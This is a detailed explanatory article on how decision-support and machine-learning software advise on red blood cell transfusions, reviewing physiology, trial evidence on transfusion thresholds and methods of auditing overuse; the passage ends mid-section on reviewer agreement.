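# Using AI to recommend blood transfusions while leaving the decision to the physician

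## The transfusion decision and the software that advises on it

A red blood cell transfusion delivers donated red cells to a patient whose own blood carries too little oxygen. US hospitals gave red cells to 3.65 million patients in 2023, at an average of 2.8 units each, according to America's Blood Centers' *New national blood donation data released*. A physician or another clinician authorized to prescribe decides whether to transfuse, and hospital software can advise on that decision. The simplest software shows an alert during ordering when the patient's laboratory values do not seem to support the order. Machine-learning models fitted to the records of past patients predict whether a new patient will receive blood or estimate how much a transfusion would help.

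### Oxygen, hemoglobin and one unit of blood

Hemoglobin, an iron-containing protein in red blood cells, carries oxygen from the lungs to the tissues. Laboratories report its concentration in grams per deciliter of blood (g/dL). The World Health Organization defines anemia as hemoglobin below 13 g/dL in men and below 12 g/dL in non-pregnant women.

Arynov, Kaidarova and Kabon (2024), in *Alternative blood transfusion triggers*, set out the arithmetic. A gram of fully saturated hemoglobin binds 1.34 mL of oxygen. At 10 g/dL, a liter of blood therefore holds about 134 mL of oxygen on its hemoglobin and only about 3 mL dissolved in the plasma, which is why extra oxygen through a mask does little for anemia. What reaches the tissues also depends on the heart:

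oxygen delivery = oxygen content of arterial blood × cardiac output

A heart that pumps 5 liters of blood a minute delivers roughly 685 mL of oxygen a minute when hemoglobin is 10 g/dL and 485 mL when it is 7 g/dL. To deliver as much oxygen at 7 g/dL as at 10 g/dL, the heart would have to pump about 7 liters a minute.

Most people can compensate for low hemoglobin, at least at rest. The body normally uses only 20 to 30% of the oxygen it receives, which leaves a reserve. In anemia, the heart pumps more blood, the tissues extract a larger share of the oxygen, and hemoglobin releases it more readily. Arynov and colleagues cite an experiment that diluted the blood of 55 healthy volunteers to a hemoglobin level of 5 g/dL. Three of them showed changes on the electrocardiogram, which caused no symptoms and were completely reversible. They also describe an 84-year-old man who lost 4.5 liters of blood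 during surgery for stomach cancer and refused transfusion on religious grounds. His oxygen consumption began to fall only when his hemoglobin was down to about 4 g/dL. He died 12 hours after surgery. The level at which the body can no longer compensate varies from person to person, and it is higher in patients whose hearts cannot raise their output.

One unit of red cells raises the hemoglobin of an average-sized adult by about 1 g/dL, according to the *Circular of Information for the Use of Human Blood and Blood Components* (2024) from the Association for the Advancement of Blood & Biotherapies (AABB). In the United States, the circular is an extension of the label on the blood bag. In the example above, going from 7 to 8 g/dL would add about 67 mL of oxygen a minute, or 14%. The measured rise per unit varies. A regression in *Patient characteristics and clinical determinants of outpatient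 red cell transfusions* gave 1.04 g/dL per unit, with smaller rises in men and in heavier or taller patients. *Efficacy and Safety of Single- Versus Double-Unit Red Blood Cell Transfusion* found rises of 1.3 g/dL after one unit and 2.1 g/dL after two in trauma patients.

### The harms of giving blood and of withholding it

A unit is also 300 to 400 mL of fluid. In transfusion-associated circulatory overload, the heart cannot handle the added volume, fluid backs up into the lungs, and the patient struggles to breathe. People with heart, lung or kidney disease are at particular risk, as are the very young and the old. Heart disease makes transfusion more dangerous, but it also makes anemia harder to tolerate.

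Transfusion-related acute lung injury also fills the lungs with fluid, but through leaking capillaries. It begins within six hours of the transfusion, and the most common cause is antibodies in the donor's blood against the recipient's white cells. Other immune reactions range from a passing fever to hemolysis, in which the recipient's antibodies destroy the donated red cells. Severe acute hemolysis usually happens because someone mixed up patients, samples or bags and the patient received blood of an incompatible ABO group. Recipients can also form new antibodies that cause no trouble until a later transfusion.

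Infection is a smaller concern in transfusion decisions than it used to be. Donor screening and genetic testing of donations have all but eliminated viral transmission in high-income countries, according to *Current perspectives and updates on transfusion strategies in critically ill anemic patients*. It is less clear whether transfusion makes patients more prone to hospital-acquired infections. *Dose–response relationship between transfusion and the incidence of infection* contrasts reviews of randomized trials, which found no difference in infection rates between transfusing at lower and at higher hemoglobin levels, with observational studies, in which infections rose with the number of units. The observational result is hard to interpret because sicker patients get more blood. This problem, called confounding by indication, affects nearly every attempt to learn the effects of transfusion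 from hospital records.

The United Kingdom tracks harm from transfusion through a national reporting scheme, Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT). In their analysis of its 2025 reports, Narayan, Hughes and Poles put the risk of death at about 1 in 40,000 blood components issued (including plasma and platelets) and the risk of serious harm at about 1 in 13,500. They list 54 deaths that were at least possibly linked to transfusion, of which one was definitely linked and 24 were due to overload. Hospitals reported no confirmed or probable cases of transmitted infection.

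Fifteen of the 54 patients died after a delay in treatment, though three of those delays involved a clotting-factor concentrate rather than blood. Delay was therefore the second-largest cause of death in a scheme set up to record the dangers of transfusion. Other evidence also suggests that withholding blood is dangerous, but it is weaker than it looks. In *Blood Transfusion Delay and Outcome in County Hospitals in Kenya*, 20% of the children who were prescribed blood but never got it died, against 12% of those who did get it. Some of the untransfused children must have died before any blood could arrive, which inflates the gap. *Avoidance of Blood Transfusion to Patients Suffering From Myocardial Injury* followed patients with damaged heart muscle and hemoglobin below 8 g/dL, and estimated survival at 80% with transfusion and 44% without, but physicians may have withheld blood from patients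 they already expected to die.

### From laboratory result to reassessment

Suppose a 72-year-old woman has a hemoglobin of 7.6 g/dL two days after a hip replacement, down from 9.1 the day before. Software can first act when the result reaches her electronic record. SHOT's *Essential standards for safe transfusion in clinical IT systems* (2026) call for an alert with decision support in severe anemia, for example below 6 g/dL. With that threshold, her result triggers no alert. A physician sees the result, examines her, and discusses with her whether she wants a transfusion.

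A physician who decides on a transfusion enters an order, and most advisory software operates at this step. Under the SHOT standards, the system checks the order against national indication codes and the patient's results, and warns the physician of any mismatch. It also proposes a single unit for an adult who is not bleeding and flags duplicate orders. The physician can override the warning but must give a reason, which the system stores for audit. The order is a request to the laboratory for blood. A prescriber must separately authorize the transfusion and document an assessment of the patient's risk of circulatory overload.

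The blood bank then needs a sample. A type and screen identifies her blood group and checks for antibodies, and a crossmatch confirms that a particular unit is compatible. If she has life-threatening bleeding, staff may give group O cells before the tests are complete. Otherwise someone collects the matched unit from storage and scans it to check that it is the right one and in date. At the bedside, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the bag. If they do not match, the system blocks the transfusion and nobody can override the block.

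Unlike that block, the warning at ordering can be overridden, because the software cannot tell whether an order outside the indication codes is a mistake or good medicine. A scanner can establish that a bag is labeled for another patient, which is wrong whatever the clinical picture. Even well-founded checks carry a risk, however. SHOT's *Using Information Technology for Safe Transfusion* (2023) warned that staff may rely on IT too much, and advised that systems should prompt people to make decisions where one is needed.

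The nurse starts the infusion slowly, since even a small volume can set off a dangerous reaction, and records vital signs throughout. The transfusion of each unit should finish within four hours. For stable patients who are not bleeding, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Restrictive haemoglobin thresholds and single unit blood transfusions toolkit* tells staff to look for signs of a reaction, ask whether the symptoms of anemia have improved and measure the hemoglobin again before anyone gives a second unit. NZBlood's *Reassess your patient* adds continuing blood loss and the physician's target hemoglobin level to these checks. Ordering two units at the outset skips the decision about whether to give the second. Software can prompt for the repeat measurement.

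### Why one hemoglobin value can call for different decisions

Guideline thresholds for transfusion vary by patient. *Updates in Red Blood Cell Transfusion Thresholds* (Gammon, 2024) summarizes AABB's recommendations that physicians should consider transfusion when hemoglobin is below 7 g/dL in stable hospitalized adults, but may choose a threshold of 7.5 g/dL for cardiac surgery patients and 8 g/dL for orthopedic surgery patients or those with existing cardiovascular disease. The woman with the new hip, at 7.6 g/dL, is above the general threshold but below the one for orthopedic surgery. Under the same guidance, physicians should also weigh symptoms, signs, other illnesses, the rate of bleeding and the patient's values.

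Hemoglobin can look reassuring early in a bleed because it is a concentration, and a patient who loses whole blood loses cells and plasma together. The level drops once fluid moves into the vessels and dilutes the remaining blood. Until then, pulse and blood pressure are better guides. Symptoms matter because they suggest that the body is failing to compensate, so chest pain at 7.8 g/dL is more worrying than the same level in someone who can walk the corridor without trouble. A patient with coronary disease who takes beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce the force of its contractions, may be unable to raise cardiac output enough. The trend matters too. A fall from 9.1 to 7.6 overnight raises suspicion of hidden bleeding, whereas a steady 7.6 over months may mean the patient has adapted.

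The hemoglobin value itself can be inaccurate. Repeat samples differ a little, intravenous fluids dilute the blood, and a sample from an arm with a running drip can read far too low. A fixed threshold of 7 therefore separates a patient at 6.9 from one at 7.1 on weak evidence that they differ. The value may also be old. *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk* (Lou, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the median of 45 US hospitals, only 57% of patients transfused in surgery had a hemoglobin check in the 90 minutes before transfusion.

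NHS Blood and Transplant's *2025 NICE QS138 audit report* (2025) indicates how often such considerations come up. It covers 1,582 transfused patients to whom the 7 g/dL threshold was meant to apply. Of these, 872 had a hemoglobin above the threshold, and the audit recorded a clinical justification for 645 of them. An alert based only on the hemoglobin value would have fired for all 872.

The patient's wishes can decide whether to transfuse, regardless of the hemoglobin level, as they did for the man with stomach cancer. Yet in the same audit, a quarter of the patients who were asked about had received no spoken or written information about their transfusion.

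Katiki, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Provider perceptions of indications for red blood cell transfusion*, surveyed hospitalists and trauma and acute care surgery clinicians at the University of Chicago in the summer of 2023 about what they consider when deciding whether to transfuse. Of 95 eligible clinicians, 85 responded, rating 30 factors as very, somewhat or not important. The factor most often rated very important was the latest hemoglobin (86%), followed by the cause of the anemia (76%), the rate of change in hemoglobin (74%), whether the anemia was acute or chronic (72%), the change from the patient's baseline (71%), and the change since the previous measurement and the patient's preference (68% each). No other factor reached two thirds. Low blood pressure or a fast pulse that did not respond to fluids got 62%, and the patient's fluid status and published guidelines got 54% each.

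Cost to the patient ranked lowest, with 71% rating it not important. More surprisingly, 38% gave that rating to exercise tolerance and 36% to functional capacity, two of the more direct signs of whether a patient is coping with anemia. And 27% gave it to the decision-support recommendations built into the hospital's electronic order form.

Yet 79 of 84 respondents said they consider the clinical context beyond the latest hemoglobin (the abstract gives 84%, which does not match the counts). Katiki and colleagues interpret this as a tension between what clinicians believe and what restrictive policies have taught them to watch. That may be part of the explanation, but the same table could also result if everyone uses context and each person uses a different piece of it. The survey comes from one academic hospital and records stated beliefs, with no link to what the respondents actually ordered.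 It still offers a practical hint for software design, because four of the seven leading factors are simple calculations on a series of laboratory values, which a computer does well, while a person has to ask about the patient's preference.

### Preparation, prediction and benefit

Tools that advise on transfusion are used to answer three questions: whether the hospital should prepare blood, whether the patient will be transfused, and whether transfusion would help. The outputs for these different questions can look identical on a screen.

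Hospitals mostly decide whether to prepare blood before surgery, because typing, screening, crossmatching and delivery take hours to days, and a delay of minutes in the operating room can threaten a life. They commonly use a chart that lists the usual blood order for each procedure. Lou and colleagues tested a replacement for the chart, S-PATH, a machine-learning model that estimates the risk of transfusion during surgery from the patient's characteristics as well as the procedure. When set to catch 96% of the patients who went on to need red cells, S-PATH recommended a type and screen for 32.5% of patients at the median hospital, compared with 51.6% for the chart. Only 1.5% of patients received red cells, so almost none of those the model flags will need them. This threshold is sensible for ordering a test that Medicare reimburses at $15.75, but it would be reckless to use it to decide whom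 to transfuse.

Predictive models estimate what will happen to a patient. Developers label past patients as transfused or not and train a model to tell the two groups apart. *Robust Meta-Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Receiving Blood Transfusion* does this for intensive-care patients without trauma. S-PATH is technically a predictive model too, since its label is also transfusion, and only its use differs. Such forecasts help with planning and managing blood stock, but the label records what physicians did. If the surgeons at a hospital transfuse everyone with hemoglobin below 9 g/dL, a good model will predict transfusion at 8.5, and its accuracy will not be evidence that those patients needed blood.

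The physician at the bedside has to judge whether transfusion will benefit this patient. That benefit is a treatment effect, the difference between how the patient would fare with transfusion and without it, and nobody ever observes both. Alerts based on a threshold rely on randomized trials, which supply an average for a group. Causal models are meant to give estimates closer to the individual. In *Investigating the feasibility of machine learning to guide personalized red blood cell transfusion*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) took intensive-care patients with sepsis and a lowest hemoglobin of 7 to 9 g/dL and paired transfused with untransfused patients who had been about equally likely to get blood. They then fitted a causal forest, an algorithm that searches for subgroups in which the difference in outcome (here, survival at 90 days) is larger or smaller. The pairing can only correct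 for what the records contain. If a physician transfused one patient because she looked gray and breathless, and nobody wrote that down, confounding by indication remains.

For the woman with the new hip, the three answers could easily differ. A type and screen before her operation was reasonable. A model trained on her hospital's records might now estimate her chance of transfusion at 80%, because the surgeons there usually transfuse when hemoglobin is below 8 g/dL. A causal model might estimate that patients like her do about as well without a transfusion. If the software displays only "80%", her physician may mistake the hospital's usual practice for a recommendation to transfuse.

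## What trials show about when to transfuse

The thresholds in transfusion software come from randomized trials that compare two rules for giving blood. Under a restrictive strategy, physicians transfuse only when hemoglobin drops below a threshold, usually 7 to 8 g/dL, while a liberal strategy sets the threshold higher, usually at 9 to 10 g/dL. In most groups of hospital patients, the restrictive strategy uses much less blood and leads to about as many deaths as the liberal one. The evidence is less settled for patients with a recent heart attack or a brain injury.

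### The trial behind the 7 g/dL threshold

Physicians long followed a "10/30" habit, transfusing when hemoglobin fell below 10 g/dL or when red cells made up less than 30% of the blood's volume. This habit historically drove transfusion in intensive care, according to Critical Care Reviews' *Foundational Trials*. The TRICC (Transfusion Requirements in Critical Care) trial overturned it. *A Multicenter, Randomized, Controlled Clinical Trial of Transfusion Requirements in Critical Care* (Hébert, Wells and colleagues, 1999) reported on 838 patients in 25 Canadian intensive care units, all with a hemoglobin of 9 g/dL or less soon after admission. In the restrictive group, physicians transfused below 7 g/dL and kept hemoglobin between 7 and 9. In the liberal group, they transfused below 10 and kept it between 10 and 12.

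Within 30 days, 18.7% of the restrictive group and 23.3% of the liberal group had died. Chance could explain the difference (P = 0.11). A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the death rates, runs from 1 percentage point in favor of the liberal strategy to 10 points in favor of the restrictive one. Patients in the liberal group received about twice as much blood, an average of 5.6 units each against 2.6, with no visible benefit. A third of the restrictive group received no blood.

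TRICC has been very influential for a trial of its size. The investigators first planned for 2,300 patients, then for 1,620, and stopped early because enrollment had dwindled. They excluded patients with active bleeding or chronic anemia and those admitted after routine heart surgery. Of the 2,039 patients whose consent they sought, fewer than half took part, and in 598 cases the physician refused. If physicians held back the patients they felt sure how to treat, the trial provides the least evidence about those patients. Canadian red cells at the time still contained donor white cells, which can provoke fever and may suppress the recipient's immune system. Many blood services now filter them out, so liberal transfusion may be less harmful today than it was in the 1990s.

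The restrictive strategy looked better in less severely ill patients and best in those under 55, among whom 5.7% died under the restrictive strategy and 13.0% under the liberal one. These subgroup results are fragile because Hébert and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons. In the final analysis, they also moved the boundary for "less severely ill" because too few patients fell below the original one. Among patients with heart disease, the death rates were close, at 20.5% under the restrictive strategy and 22.9% under the liberal one. The investigators concluded that the restrictive strategy was at least as good as the liberal one, except possibly in patients with a heart attack or unstable angina. A large trial tested the exception for heart attacks 24 years later.

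### The pooled evidence

*Is it safe to use lower blood counts*, a systematic review that Cochrane updated in October 2025, covers 61 trials of transfusion thresholds in 27,639 adults. Patients under restrictive strategies were 42% less likely to receive any red cells. Their risk of dying within 30 days was 1.01 times the risk under liberal strategies, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.14. If 90 of every 1,000 patients died under a liberal strategy, that interval would mean 81 to 103 deaths per 1,000 under a restrictive one. Rates of heart attack, stroke, blood clots and infection did not differ clearly either, and transfusion reactions were about half as common under restrictive strategies. The eight trials in children also showed no clear difference in deaths, but the confidence interval was much wider (0.72 to 2.08).

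The review found two exceptions. In gastrointestinal bleeding, the restrictive strategy reduced 30-day mortality by about a third (risk ratio 0.63, from four trials with 1,574 patients). One proposed explanation is that the extra blood volume from transfusion raises pressure in the bleeding veins, especially in people with liver disease. In acute brain injury, the other exception, the evidence favors the liberal strategy.

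AABB's 2023 guideline used this kind of evidence to set thresholds of 7, 7.5 and 8 g/dL for different groups of patients. The thresholds differ largely because investigators chose different ones to test, not because the trials measured different needs. The threshold of 8 for orthopedic surgery comes partly from FOCUS, a trial in older patients with cardiovascular risk who had broken a hip. *Restrictive vs. liberal blood transfusion strategies in Africa* reports that in FOCUS, transfusing at 8 g/dL or for symptoms did as well as keeping hemoglobin at 10 or above, in both survival and recovery of walking. Because FOCUS compared 8 with 10, it offers no evidence that the woman with the new hip, at 7.6, would do better with a transfusion than without one.

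### After a heart attack

Heart disease makes both anemia and transfusion more dangerous, so physiology alone cannot show which transfusion threshold is best after a heart attack. *Restrictive or Liberal Transfusion Strategy in Myocardial Infarction and Anemia* (Carson and Brooks, 2023) reports the largest trial of this question, MINT (Myocardial Ischemia and Transfusion), which included 3,504 patients in six countries who had a heart attack and a hemoglobin below 10 g/dL. Physicians gave patients in the liberal group one unit immediately and then enough to keep hemoglobin at 10 or above. In the restrictive group, physicians were allowed but not required to transfuse when hemoglobin was below 8. The protocol strongly recommended transfusion when it was below 7 or when drugs failed to control chest pain.

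Within 30 days, 16.9% of the restrictive group and 14.5% of the liberal group had died or had another heart attack. The risk ratio was 1.15, with a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.34, so the trial narrowly failed to show a benefit from liberal transfusion. The trial was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% relative difference, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. If the observed difference is real, physicians would have to treat about 43 patients liberally, using about 75 extra units of blood, to prevent one death or heart attack.

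Cardiac deaths differed more sharply, at 5.5% in the restrictive group and 3.2% in the liberal group. This result is less convincing than it looks because Carson and Brooks did not adjust for the number of outcomes they examined. Hospital staff also knew which strategy each patient was on, and the independent committee reviewed only heart attacks, not causes of death. Subtracting cardiac deaths from all deaths leaves 4.4% in the restrictive group and 5.1% in the liberal group, so part of the gap may come from how staff classified deaths.

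Heart failure rates in the MINT trial were similar under the two strategies, despite fears that liberal transfusion would raise them. The American College of Cardiology's *Transfusion Threshold in Myocardial Infarction* (2024) gives rates of 5.8% under the restrictive strategy and 6.3% under the liberal one. But physicians could delay a transfusion in patients with too much fluid, and 13.7% of the liberal group stopped following the protocol, compared with 2.6% of the restrictive group. Because MINT tested a liberal strategy that physicians could interrupt, its results don't establish the safety of software that recommends transfusion at every hemoglobin value below 10 g/dL.

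Two further analyses examined whether some patients benefit more than others. According to MDedge, exploratory results favored liberal transfusion in type 1 heart attacks, where a ruptured plaque blocks the artery. One might have expected transfusion to help most in type 2, where the heart needs more oxygen than it gets but no artery is newly blocked. *Effect of Age on Restrictive and Liberal Transfusion Outcomes* (2026) found no significant sign that the effect depends on age.

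In August 2025 an international panel convened by AABB recommended the liberal strategy for hospitalized patients with an acute heart attack and a hemoglobin below 10 g/dL. The panel relied on an estimate from four trials with 4,311 patients, which put deaths within 30 days at 93 per 1,000 under restrictive strategies and 81 under liberal ones (AABB, *Expert Panel Recommends Liberal Transfusion Strategy for Hospitalized Patients With AMI*, 2025). The confidence interval for the difference runs from 26 fewer deaths per 1,000 under the liberal strategy to 6 more (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, *Current advances in 2025*, 2026). The panel made its recommendation conditional because the evidence was of low certainty and blood is scarce.

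American and Canadian cardiology guidelines also lean toward liberal transfusion here, though the American one says only that it "may be reasonable". In an editorial described in the American College of Cardiology's *New International AMI Treatment Guideline Focuses on Hemoglobin Transfusion Strategy*, Julianah Oguntala and Andrew Yan argued that physicians overuse transfusion after heart attacks and that its potential harms outweigh its benefits. Both positions fit the data, since the interval runs from 6 extra deaths to 26 fewer. A hospital still has to choose what its software will do at 8.8 g/dL, where an alert with a threshold of 8 would flag an order that follows AABB's advice.

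### Surgery in patients with a vulnerable heart

Many surgical patients have diseased arteries but have not just had a heart attack. The TOP trial (Transfusion Trigger after Operations in High Cardiac Risk Patients) enrolled 1,428 US veterans whose hemoglobin fell below 10 g/dL after major vascular or general surgery. *Liberal or Restrictive Postoperative Transfusion in Patients at High Cardiac Risk* (2025) compares a liberal transfusion threshold of 10 g/dL with a restrictive one of 7 g/dL. Within 90 days, 9.1% of the liberal group and 10.1% of the restrictive group had died or had a heart attack, a procedure to reopen a coronary artery, kidney failure or a stroke. The risk ratio was 0.90, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.24, wide enough to include both substantial benefit and substantial harm from the liberal threshold.

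Other cardiac complications (arrhythmias, heart failure and nonfatal cardiac arrest) were more frequent in the restrictive group, at 9.9% against 5.9%. This was one of five secondary outcomes, which raises the chance that at least one would differ by luck. The investigators used a stricter 99% confidence interval, which ran from 0.36 to 0.98, just below 1, the value for no effect. New or worsening heart failure affected 5.8% of the restrictive group and 4.0% of the liberal group, according to AABB's *Liberal Transfusions Do Not Appear to Offer Advantage Over Restrictive Strategy* (2025). If fluid overload from transfusion were the main cause, the liberal group would be expected to have more heart failure. A heart that must pump harder for days to make up for anemia may fail, but the investigators cautioned that differences in intravenous fluids and diuretics probably contributed.

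Clinicians disagree about how to apply the result. In comments collected by the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, one reader wanted a nuanced approach to each patient instead of firm conclusions about thresholds, while a vascular surgeon thought the result supported current restrictive practice. The trial also gives limited guidance on a woman having a hip replacement, because 98% of the participants were men and 91% had vascular surgery.

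A German trial called LIBERAL is closer to her case. Its designers, Gama de Abreu, Sander and colleagues, reasoned that older people are less able to compensate for anemia. The trial enrolls patients aged 70 or over whose hemoglobin falls to 9 g/dL or below during non-cardiac surgery or in the three days after it. Physicians give patients in the liberal group a unit whenever hemoglobin is at or below 9, and for patients in the restrictive group they wait until it reaches 7.5. At 7.6, the 72-year-old would get blood only in the liberal group. CenterWatch's *Liberal Transfusion Strategy in Elderly Patients* lists a planned enrollment of 2,470 and an estimated completion date of July 31, 2026. The investigators had published no results by early December.

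### Brain injury

The brain has almost no store of oxygen, and an injured brain may be unable to increase its blood flow when hemoglobin falls. Only 39 of TRICC's 838 participants had a neurological primary diagnosis, too few to show what patients with brain injuries need. Three large trials have since addressed the question, and *Liberal versus restrictive transfusion strategies in patients with acute brain injury* (Manasrah, Alayidh and colleagues, 2025) describes their designs.

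| Trial | Patients | Liberal threshold | Restrictive threshold | Poor neurological outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN | 820 with traumatic injury or bleeding in or around the brain | 9 g/dL | 7 g/dL | Less common with liberal strategy at 6 months |
| HEMOTION | 736 with traumatic injury | 10 g/dL | 7 g/dL | No significant difference at 6 months |
| SAHaRA | 732 with bleeding from a burst aneurysm | 10 g/dL, mandatory | 8 g/dL, optional | No significant difference at 12 months |

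In TRAIN, 62.6% of the liberal group had a poor outcome, against 72.6% of the restrictive group. Cochrane combined four trials and found that poor outcomes were 14% more common under restrictive strategies (risk ratio 1.14, interval 1.05 to 1.22). Manasrah and colleagues combined five and reported no significant difference, but their estimate is nearly the same as Cochrane's, though less precise. They divided the liberal risk by the restrictive risk and got 0.90. Dividing the other way, as Cochrane did, gives 1.11 (interval 0.97 to 1.27).

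It is less clear how far to trust these results. Cochrane rated the certainty of its result as moderate, but Manasrah and colleagues rated theirs as very low, partly because the trials had inconsistent results and measured recovery on different scales. Deaths barely differed between the strategies, so any benefit of extra blood lies in how well survivors can walk, speak and look after themselves. A tool designed only to reduce deaths would miss that benefit.

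### A comparison of policies

A threshold trial measures the average effect of adopting one policy instead of another. Suppose transfusing at 8 g/dL lowers the risk of death from 10% to 8% in half the patients and raises it from 10% to 12% in the other half. The death rate will be 10% in both arms, and the risk ratio will be 1.0. A larger trial would produce the same risk ratio with a narrower confidence interval. An average effect of zero can mean that transfusion makes no difference to anyone, or that it helps some patients and harms as many others.

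Investigators can divide patients into subgroups, as they did by age in TRICC and MINT, but each subgroup is smaller than the trial, and they can examine only a few characteristics before chance findings accumulate. Hospital records cover far more patients, so some developers try to estimate individual effects from them, but confounding by indication can still bias those estimates. *Impact of red blood cell transfusion on clinical outcomes after cardiovascular surgery*, a meta-analysis that compared transfused with untransfused patients, states that its results do not support any particular threshold.

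The trials also leave questions about individual transfusion orders unanswered. In TRICC, two thirds of the restrictive group also received blood, so the trial mostly compared less blood with more blood over a stay in intensive care and did not isolate the effect of a single unit. Physicians in both arms of TRICC and TOP transfused below 7 g/dL, so neither trial measured what happens when they withhold blood at 6.5. The case for transfusing at such levels rests on physiology and on weaker, observational evidence.

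The trials tested thresholds that were less rigid than the ones a computer can apply. The restrictive arms of MINT and SAHaRA made transfusion optional below 8 g/dL, and FOCUS allowed it above 8 for patients with symptoms. *Current perspectives and updates on transfusion strategies in critically ill anemic patients* calls the two strategies "experimental constructs" and notes that physicians in routine care seldom follow either strictly. A program that approved every order at 7.9 and rejected every order at 8.1 would apply a policy these trials never evaluated.

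### Triggers based on oxygen supply

An alternative is to transfuse when measurements suggest that the tissues are short of oxygen. The best-known such measurement is central venous oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin still carrying oxygen in blood returning to the heart. It drops as the tissues extract a larger share of the oxygen.

Suppose a patient's tissues use 200 mL of oxygen a minute and the heart pumps 5 liters of blood a minute. At a hemoglobin of 10 g/dL, the tissues take about 30% of the oxygen delivered, and the blood returns to the heart about 70% saturated. At 7 g/dL, they must take about 40%, and the saturation of the returning blood falls to just under 60%. If the heart can raise its output to 7 liters a minute, the saturation recovers to about 70% with hemoglobin still at 7. Measuring this saturation can therefore distinguish a patient who is compensating from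 one who is not, which measuring hemoglobin alone cannot do.

In sepsis, the tissues may fail to take up the oxygen that reaches them, so venous oxygen saturation can look normal in a seriously ill patient. A low saturation can also result from a weak heart, and drugs that strengthen its contractions may then help more than red cells. Lactate, which builds up when cells produce energy without enough oxygen, also rises for reasons that transfusion will not fix, such as liver failure.

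Cochrane found nine trials of physiological triggers in adults, with 3,818 participants, and one trial with 100 children. The trials tested such different measurements in such different patients that the reviewers could not combine the results or say which trigger works best. Central venous saturation is also hard to use in practice, because measuring it requires a catheter in a large vein near the heart. Intensive-care patients often have one already, but the woman with the new hip almost certainly does not. For her, software would have to rely on pulse, blood pressure and any symptoms the staff have recorded.

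## How transfusion overuse is measured

A transfusion counts as overuse when its expected benefit to the patient does not justify its risks and cost. Hospital records do not show that benefit, so auditors estimate overuse indirectly. Some calculate figures from laboratory and blood bank data, and others read patients' charts and judge each transfusion against written criteria. Depending on the method, the overuse rate for the same set of transfusions can be 5% or 80%.

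### Measures a computer can calculate

Hospitals can obtain these measures from electronic records without anyone opening a chart.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share above a threshold | Transfusions with a last hemoglobin at or above the threshold ÷ all transfusions |
| Hemoglobin before or after transfusion | Mean or median of the last result before, or the first result after |
| Share of multi-unit orders | Orders for two or more units ÷ all orders |
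| Units per 100 patient-days | 100 × units transfused ÷ total days patients spent in the hospital |
| Units per admission | Units transfused ÷ admissions |

The share of transfusions ordered above a hemoglobin threshold is the measure most closely linked to the trials. Mistry, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *General improvements versus interruptive or non-interruptive alerts in the blood order set*, used a strict version in a trial at a Colorado hospital. An order followed guidelines if it was for one unit at a hemoglobin below 7 g/dL or two units below 6, and they labeled every other order "potentially guideline discordant". They included "potentially" because the measure leaves out the patient's condition. An order at 7.8 g/dL for someone with chest pain counts as overuse, while a one-unit order at 6.8 for someone whose blood is only diluted counts as correct. SHOT's *Inappropriate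 and Unnecessary Transfusion* (2009) classes a transfusion based on a false laboratory result as inappropriate, but a threshold measure would count the same transfusion as correct if the false result were low enough.

Average hemoglobin before transfusion is easy to track over time. Norgaard, Honnens De Lichtenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Monitoring compliance with transfusion guidelines in hospital departments by electronic data capture*, found a median of 8.9 g/dL at a Danish hospital. But a hospital that transfuses every patient at 8 g/dL has the same average as one that transfuses half of them at 7 and half at 9.

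A patient's hemoglobin after transfusion can show that the dose was too large. Barr, Donnelly and colleagues (2011), in *The appropriateness of red blood cell use and the extent of overtransfusion*, reviewed 1,474 transfusion episodes in Northern Ireland. They called a patient overtransfused if hemoglobin ended up more than 2 g/dL above the threshold for that patient. Of the patients for whom transfusion was appropriate, 19% were overtransfused. This was most common in women and in patients under 65 kg, whose hemoglobin rises more with each unit. Some auditors look at hemoglobin at discharge instead. In *Patient blood transfusion management* (2012), about a quarter of the transfused patients at one hospital were discharged with hemoglobin above 10 g/dL. But hemoglobin also rises when a patient loses excess fluid, so a high value at discharge does not prove that the last unit was unnecessary.

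The same study found that 76% of transfusions consisted of an even number of units, which is hard to explain except by a habit of ordering blood in pairs. Choosing Wisely Canada's *Using Blood Wisely* (2024) asks hospitals to give a single unit in at least 65% of transfusion episodes. *A clinical audit of red blood cell transfusion practices* found that a South African district hospital did so in 53%. This measure ignores whether the patient needed the first unit, and hospitals that treat many bleeding patients will do badly on it. It also counts episodes rather than units. If 65 of 100 episodes involve one unit and 35 involve two, the hospital meets the benchmark, yet patients received 70 of the 135 units in pairs.

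The simplest measure is total volume. Metcalf, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring and feedback using data in transfusion medicine*, surveyed nine hospitals on three continents. All nine tracked the number of transfusions, and seven tracked whether transfusions were appropriate. These hospitals had volunteered through a transfusion research network, so other hospitals may well track less. Units per 100 patient-days will rise if a hospital sends patients home a day earlier, even if no physician transfuses differently. Low volume is also weak evidence that individual transfusions were appropriate. Czempik, Wilczek and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriateness of Allogeneic Red Blood Cell Transfusions in Non-Bleeding Patients*, counted only about one unit per 100 patient-days at a Polish teaching hospital, but judged 74% of those units inappropriate.

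### Chart review and reviewer agreement

Chart review is slow, but it lets a reviewer take symptoms, bleeding and other illnesses into account. Spradbrow, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating appropriate red blood cell transfusions*, tested whether it is necessary. At each of 10 Ontario hospitals, two reviewers assessed whether 30 transfused units were appropriate, then assessed further blocks of 10 until a new block changed the cumulative percentage of appropriate units by less than 3 percentage points. The reviewers judged 78% of the 498 units appropriate.

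Spradbrow and colleagues then compared these judgments with simple measures, including the share of single-unit transfusions and units per 100 patient-days. None correlated significantly with chart review across the hospitals. But with only ten hospitals, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. The evidence against simple measures is stronger for individual transfusions. The best simple measure, a hemoglobin below 8 g/dL before transfusion, misclassified 24% of them, while a rule that approved every transfusion would have misclassified 22%.

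One recommendation is to audit 50 transfusions per hospital. That is enough to find a serious problem, but if 78% of transfusions are appropriate, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. A hospital could not tell from two such audits that it had improved from 78% to 83%.

Researchers usually express the agreement between reviewers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

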